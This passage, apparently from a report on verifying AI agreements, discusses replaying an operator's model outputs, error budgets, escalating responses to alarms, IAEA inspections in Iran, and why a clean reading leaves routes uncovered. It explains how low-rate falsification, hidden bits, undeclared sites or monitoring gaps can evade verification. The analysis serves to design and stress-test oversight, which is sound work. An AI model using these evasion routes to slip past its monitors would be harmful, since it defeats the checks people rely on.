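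Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a fault budget for the verification equipment. Extending such a budget to mismatches in the operator's answers would be risky. Suppose the verifier replays 3,200 answers a day and tolerates ten unexplained mismatches a month. An operator that falsified one answer in 20,000 would exceed that limit in only about one month in 100. At a site that produces 4.3 billion answers a day, one in 20,000 is about 215,000 false answers a day. If a single mismatch exposed the operator, it could falsify only about 2,600 a day and still have an even chance of going undetected for a year.

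Genuine hardware errors are too rare to justify such a large error budget. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. For 100,000 such devices, that is about one error every two weeks, and a random check would almost never select the affected answer. An accelerator contains several memory devices, so its rate would be somewhat higher. Software errors are probably much more common, and the parties could measure them in a trial.

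The pattern of mismatches can also hint at their cause. Because replay checks each token separately, a brief error would often cause a mismatch at only one token, while an answer from a different model would usually fail in many places. But an operator hiding a few bits could produce the same pattern as a brief error, so investigators would need more evidence.

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings:

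1. The verifier asks for clarification, for example through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the suspicious facility or activity more closely. If it moved all its daily replays from a site with 174 pods to one suspicious pod, it would check that pod's answers 174 times as often.
3. It uses more intrusive checks. Tests may reveal more than a yes or no, and people may inspect the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's own employees. As a last step, the verifier may read the operator's code.
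4. In extreme cases, it demands that the operator switch off some or all of its accelerators during the investigation. At the $17,500 a day that an idle pod costs, this comes to $3 million a day for the site, not counting lost customers.
5. The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that an operator can't build a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

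The third step gives a dishonest verifier a reason to cause false alarms, because each one could bring it closer to the operator's secrets. This is a good reason for engineers from both sides to examine the faulty equipment together before anyone opens confidential records.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed several of these steps at Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. During an unannounced inspection on 21 January 2023, they found a change to the equipment that Iran had not declared in advance, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). The next day, they took samples containing particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60 per cent.

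The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) says that the agency then asked Iran for an explanation and stepped up its inspections. Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred while it was starting the process or replacing a cylinder. Inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the plant's product since November 2022 and found uranium enriched to no more than 60 per cent. After checking Iran's operating data, the agency wrote on 30 March that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage.

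That cautious answer came 67 days after the sample, even though the inspectors had an advantage that an AI verifier may lack. The cylinder held the accumulated product, so a second measurement could test whether the particles came from a brief fluctuation or from sustained production. A secret research result may leave nothing comparable behind. The nearest equivalents are stored hashes, power readings and camera footage, and the verifier can consult them only if it collected them before the alarm.

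### What silence leaves open

An alarm at least gives investigators a time and place to examine. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence because an instrument detects activity only on the routes it covers.

Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator is cheating. Its instruments cover half the routes the operator might use, and they detect 95 per cent of the cheating on those routes. An honest operator has a 1 per cent chance of a confirmed false alarm. A confirmed alarm would then raise the verifier's estimate from 10 to 84 per cent, while the absence of an alarm would lower it only to 5.5 per cent.

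Better instruments on the same routes would hardly help, because even with perfect detection, the absence of an alarm would lower the estimate only to 5.3 per cent. If the original instruments covered every route, the absence of an alarm would lower it to 0.6 per cent. If the operator knows which routes are uncovered and would use only those, the estimate stays at 10 per cent when there is no alarm.

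A gap in monitoring can leave the verifier uncertain even after monitoring resumes. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. The IAEA later reported that even if Iran resumed full cooperation, it could not exclude the possibility that Iran had meanwhile produced far more centrifuges than inspectors had previously observed. It would have to establish a new baseline. At an AI site, a much shorter gap could do lasting damage. If a tap on a one-gigabit-per-second link failed for a day while traffic continued, the operator could send out a 1-terabyte model ten times.

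Instruments at declared sites also cannot detect activity at undeclared ones. The IAEA found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. It concluded that one of them, Varamin, had been a pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003, but inspectors did not take samples there until 2020. A secret data centre could likewise operate while every tap at the known sites gave clean readings.

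The verifier should therefore report a clean reading only as a finding that the instruments detected no violation on specified routes during a specified period, and give their tested detection rate. To measure that rate, it could have its own people try to smuggle data out without warning the guards. If the guards stopped all of 30 realistic attempts, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that they stop at least nine in ten, but only for the methods the testers had thought of.
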